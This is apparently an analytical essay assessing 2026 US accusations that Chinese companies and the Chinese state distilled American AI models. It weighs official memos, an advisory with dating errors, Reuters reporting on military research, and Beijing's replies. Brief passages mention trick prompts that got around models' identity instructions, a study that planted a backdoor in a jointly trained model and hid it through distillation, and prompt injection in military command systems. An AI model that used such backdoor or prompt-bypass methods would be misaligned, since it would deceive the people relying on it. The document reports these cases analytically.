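On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, set out the administration's position in a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios wrote of "coordinated campaigns" that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Neither phrase establishes that a state was involved, because a single company can coordinate accounts, and a proxy account hides its user whether or not that person acts for a government. The number of accounts is close to the figure Anthropic disclosed in February, so the memo may add little independent evidence.

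Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also warned of cheap imitations without guardrails, but extraction would have these effects whether or not any official knew about it.

The memo came about three weeks before a planned visit by President Trump to Beijing. O'Brien, in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, quotes an analyst who thought Trump might not want to "rock the boat" with Xi Jinping before the trip. If so, the White House had a reason to leave out an accusation of state direction even if it had evidence for one, so the omission is only weak evidence that it had none. The analyst also thought developers would have trouble separating unauthorised distillation from the vast number of legitimate requests. Toner (2026) told senators that the companies' monitoring has had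 "mixed success", so the February counts may be incomplete.

The State Department followed with a cable to American embassies and consulates around the world. Fudan University, citing Reuters, quotes it as warning of "widespread efforts by Chinese companies" to steal intellectual property from American AI laboratories. In that passage, the State Department accuses companies and makes no claim about whether anyone instructed them. TechRadar nevertheless summarised the cable as the State Department's view that "China is stealing US intellectual property", which is a different accusation because it names the country instead of companies.

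The Fudan article argues that Washington used the cable to bring a domestic policy agenda into diplomacy. It also argues that an April Senate hearing, titled "Stealth Stealing", extended an old story about Chinese theft to distillation. The criticism is partly fair, because American officials do use "theft" for conduct that may be only a breach of contract. But a political motive for the accusation would not disprove the 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

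### July's accusations against Moonshot

In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to Axios. Other reports identify the model as Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied building its new Kimi K3 that way. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July by accusing many American companies of distilling Chinese models.

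The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said that the government had found American models' watermarks in many Chinese models. If officials published the test and its error rate, the finding could be strong evidence of copying. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) treats a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences as support for Bessent's claim. The researchers used trick prompts to bypass Chinese models' instructions about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek's V3 named OpenAI as its creator. But these answers are not watermarks, and models regularly misidentify their maker without having copied another model.

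None of this evidence concerns the Chinese government. If Bessent is right, Chinese developers trained on American models' text, possibly without knowing where it came from.

### What military researchers did themselves

The clearest evidence of state involvement came from papers that Chinese researchers published openly. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, analysed more than 60 of them and shared the analysis with Reuters. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters checked the papers and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

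The best-documented case is distillation by a state body, the army's Unit 96941, which trained its own model on GPT-3.5's summaries of software code. The researchers wanted a model they could run inside military networks because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Cheung reports that they found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters calls the unit an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

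In another case, researchers at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, worked with Xidian University to collect eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT. They corrected the weaker answers by hand before training a model on the set. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for software that could monitor social media. That university is not a military unit, so its project is a less certain example of distillation by the state.

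The total of more than 80 papers and patents includes projects for which Reuters doesn't report an American teacher model, so it isn't a count of copied American models. One project, at the National University of Defence Technology, aimed to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. Another, at the Academy of Military Sciences, was on recognising targets at sea. Cheung found that most of the distillation research for public security seems to use Chinese models.

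Some of Cheung's interpretations also go further than the papers cited. Cheung presents a study from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from its victims. According to its title and Cheung's own note, the study is about planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together, and it uses distillation to make the tampered model look normal. This attack does not involve copying an American model. Three references also seem to be mixed up. The source cited for the Claude project is a paper on prompt injection in military command systems, which matches a different experiment in Cheung's text. These problems do not undermine the cases that Reuters checked, but they are a reason to look up a paper before relying on Cheung's description of it.

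The experiments are also old. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe tests on models from 2023 and 2024. Current military work could be much more advanced.

For private companies, the papers are relevant mainly to motive. An officer who finds American models' answers useful might ask a company to supply some, though the papers also show that the military can collect them without a company's help. To connect the military to a company, an investigator would need something like a purchase order from a military laboratory to Moonshot, and neither Cheung nor Reuters reports one. The version of the Reuters story on MyJoyOnline also reports that central and local governments have directed subsidies and research funding to "model lightweighting", meaning AI small enough for drones, satellites and similar devices. This funding encourages distillation,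 but a company could get it by shrinking a Chinese model.

Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, argues that American developers' terms against distillation are practically unenforceable. He proposes that Beijing create a compulsory licence allowing Chinese companies to distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. If China adopted such a law, the law itself would be evidence that the state encouraged extraction under it. An academic's proposal, however, is evidence only that some people in China want the state to play a larger role.

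### "Awareness" in the September advisory

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI on 8 September is the most detailed official accusation, but people have misquoted it on the central question of whether Beijing directs the distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described a practice "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. The article does not put those words in quotation marks or give a separate source for them.

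In the two passages of their advisory on the subject, NSA, CISA and FBI wrote only that the government was probably aware of the distillation. They did not say whether the government encouraged or directed it. According to ExecutiveGov's outline, the rest of the advisory is a technical guide to how distillation works, what signs it leaves and how to stop it.

The phrase "tacitly encouraged" makes the accusation stronger, because encouragement implies more involvement than awareness. The paraphrase also weakens the accusation by adding "not directed", which says there were no orders when the agencies did not say whether there were any. The same article calls DeepSeek's V3 model "R3" and dates the White House's July accusation against Moonshot to June, so the wording is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of inside knowledge.

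The agencies published no evidence of the awareness itself. The talks in Chengdu show that Chinese regulators had heard the allegation by July 2026, but the campaigns the agencies date most precisely began in 2024 and 2025.

### Models that came out too late

The advisory's lists of copied models contain several errors that readers can check against release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table compares the listed models with DeepSeek's later versions of R1 and V3.

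| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Next version of R1 or V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, late May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
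| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI has not released models under those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

The agencies' dates and their list of American models can't both be right. They describe R1 as "released in early 2025", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist until well after mid-2025. If "R1 and V3" means every model DeepSeek released under those names, each American model came out before at least one of them, but that reading doesn't fit the agencies' description of R1.

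The explanation also weakens the charge about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Of the models on the agencies' list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini were available in time to help train R1, and OpenAI built none of them specifically for step-by-step reasoning. The list omits OpenAI's o1, which Rawat and colleagues' test ranked among R1's most likely teachers. DeepSeek may well have copied o1, as OpenAI's allegations suggest, but the agencies' list doesn't support that.

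The paragraph on MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among others, to improve its M2 model. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. An update to M2 that December could explain the discrepancy.

The agencies' list for Moonshot has eighteen entries. One is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download it, change it and use it commercially. Training on its answers is distillation but not extraction, because Moonshot did not need a false account and broke no terms against such training. Another entry, "Nano Banana", is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the agencies list separately. So the often-repeated figure of eighteen models includes one that Moonshot was free to use and probably counts another twice.

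The agencies may have combined records of which models each company queried with a separate judgement about which products it trained. That would explain the errors, and the records could still be accurate where the judgement is wrong. But companies also query models for reasons other than distillation. The agencies themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary programming, and companies query rivals' models to compare them with their own.

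They were also more confident than others about how much the six companies gained from distillation, calling it the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Cheung, who has little sympathy for the companies, calls distillation's role in China's AI industry important but "not decisive".

These errors don't bear directly on the state's role. But the lists are less exact than they look, and their apparent exactness may lead readers to trust the agencies' claim about Beijing, which appears beside them.

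### Beijing's replies to the advisory

Three Chinese bodies rejected the advisory within days. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called it a deliberate attack on the development of AI in China. The Foreign Ministry dismissed "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest answer. Chen and Li report that it called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and accused Washington of "technological hegemony" and of trying to suppress competition.

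In defending distillation as a neutral technique, the ministry doesn't answer the agencies' complaint about disguised accounts and broken terms of service, or address what officials knew.

The ministry's charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss. CyberScoop points out that authors, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. The criticism is fair, but it is not evidence about whether Moonshot or DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts.

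### SCSP's October report

In October the SCSP report brought much of this material together. Its web edition is unusually careful about the limits of the evidence. It labels Anthropic's figures as provider allegations that nobody has independently verified. A diagram shows American models' answers passing through relay services into Chinese models and then into "state systems", with a warning that it shows an overall mechanism, not a chain traced for every model.

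The headline figure is more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, but the counts for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. SCSP notes the difference but doesn't explain it. It probably comes from rounding, since Anthropic's total of 16 million in February and its 28.8 million for Alibaba add up to exactly 44.8 million. Both figures therefore come from Anthropic's logs, and SCSP's report doesn't independently confirm them.

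SCSP also charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The widening may count against extraction as the main reason for Chinese progress, since the US agencies say several of the campaigns were under way during 2025. But American models were also improving quickly, and the gap might have grown more without extraction. SCSP warns that the earlier narrowing does not establish a cause.

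On the state, SCSP documents government use of finished DeepSeek and Alibaba models, which is evidence of benefit but not of direction.

### Government documents that promote distillation

Reuters published its second review on 17 November, just before a summit where Trump and Xi expected to meet. It covers more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that distillation has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, that companies have developed software to automate it, and that specialist workers prepare the training material.

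In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan describe having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Meituan has obvious commercial uses for better software, so the project can be explained without a government order.

Officials could have read these papers, because they were published openly. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba's researchers described how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training data. This makes it more likely that somebody in government knew of such work before the American accusations of 2026. It is weaker evidence that officials knew of campaigns run through false accounts, which companies had good reason not to publish.

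The government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction to distil American models, so they support calling distillation in general "state-encouraged". Reuters reports no government document that rewards or promotes using a foreign model against its owner's terms.

### "Those developers answer to Beijing"

Three days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the chairmen wrote that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing". They cited state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which keep the developers in business despite heavy losses.

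They also cited a policy that is closer to an instruction. China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The policy is real, and it supports the claim that Beijing encourages companies to publish their models for the world to use. It could support a claim of direction if officials had told a particular company to publish a particular model. But the policy concerns what companies do with a finished model, and a company can follow it with a model trained on its own data.

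In the foreword, the chairmen move from a claim about companies to one about a government without adding any evidence. They first attribute the false accounts to "major PRC developers", citing federal investigations, and then write that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The joint report has a classified annex, which might contain more evidence, but the public cannot assess it.

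The joint report also draws on the September advisory, so it is not a separate source on the extraction. The agencies behind the advisory may have had their own intelligence, but they did not publish enough to show how much of their case was independent of the developers.

### The claims compared

The last column gives the highest degree of state involvement that the published evidence supports, and the act it applies to. "None shown" means the evidence is also consistent with the state knowing nothing about the extraction.

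| Date in 2026 | Claim | Published evidence | Highest degree supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House Select Committee on the CCP: extraction is "state-adjacent, and strategically directed" | Developers' disclosures, relay services' websites, rulings on two carriers | State-tolerated for the relay trade, with the June warning; none shown for companies' extraction |
| 23 April | White House memo: "coordinated campaigns" | Account numbers similar to Anthropic's | None shown |
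| April | State Department cable: Chinese companies steal from American laboratories | Names of three companies | None shown |
| July | White House and Treasury: Moonshot copied a Claude model, and many Chinese models carry American watermarks | No published test | None shown |
| July | Reuters and Cheung: military researchers trained on American models' outputs | Published papers and patents | State-conducted for the military's own work; none shown for private companies |
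| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI: six companies extracted models, "likely with Chinese government awareness" | Lists of models with errors in dates; nothing published on awareness | State-tolerated at most, if the agencies are right and officials could have stopped it |
| October | SCSP: extracted capabilities may reach state systems | Anthropic's counts, and state use of finished models | None shown for extraction |
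| 17 November | Reuters: Beijing encourages distillation | Government documents | State-encouraged for distillation in general; none shown for extraction |
| 20 November | House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee: developers "answer to Beijing" | State funding and a State Council policy | State-encouraged for publishing open models; none shown for extraction |
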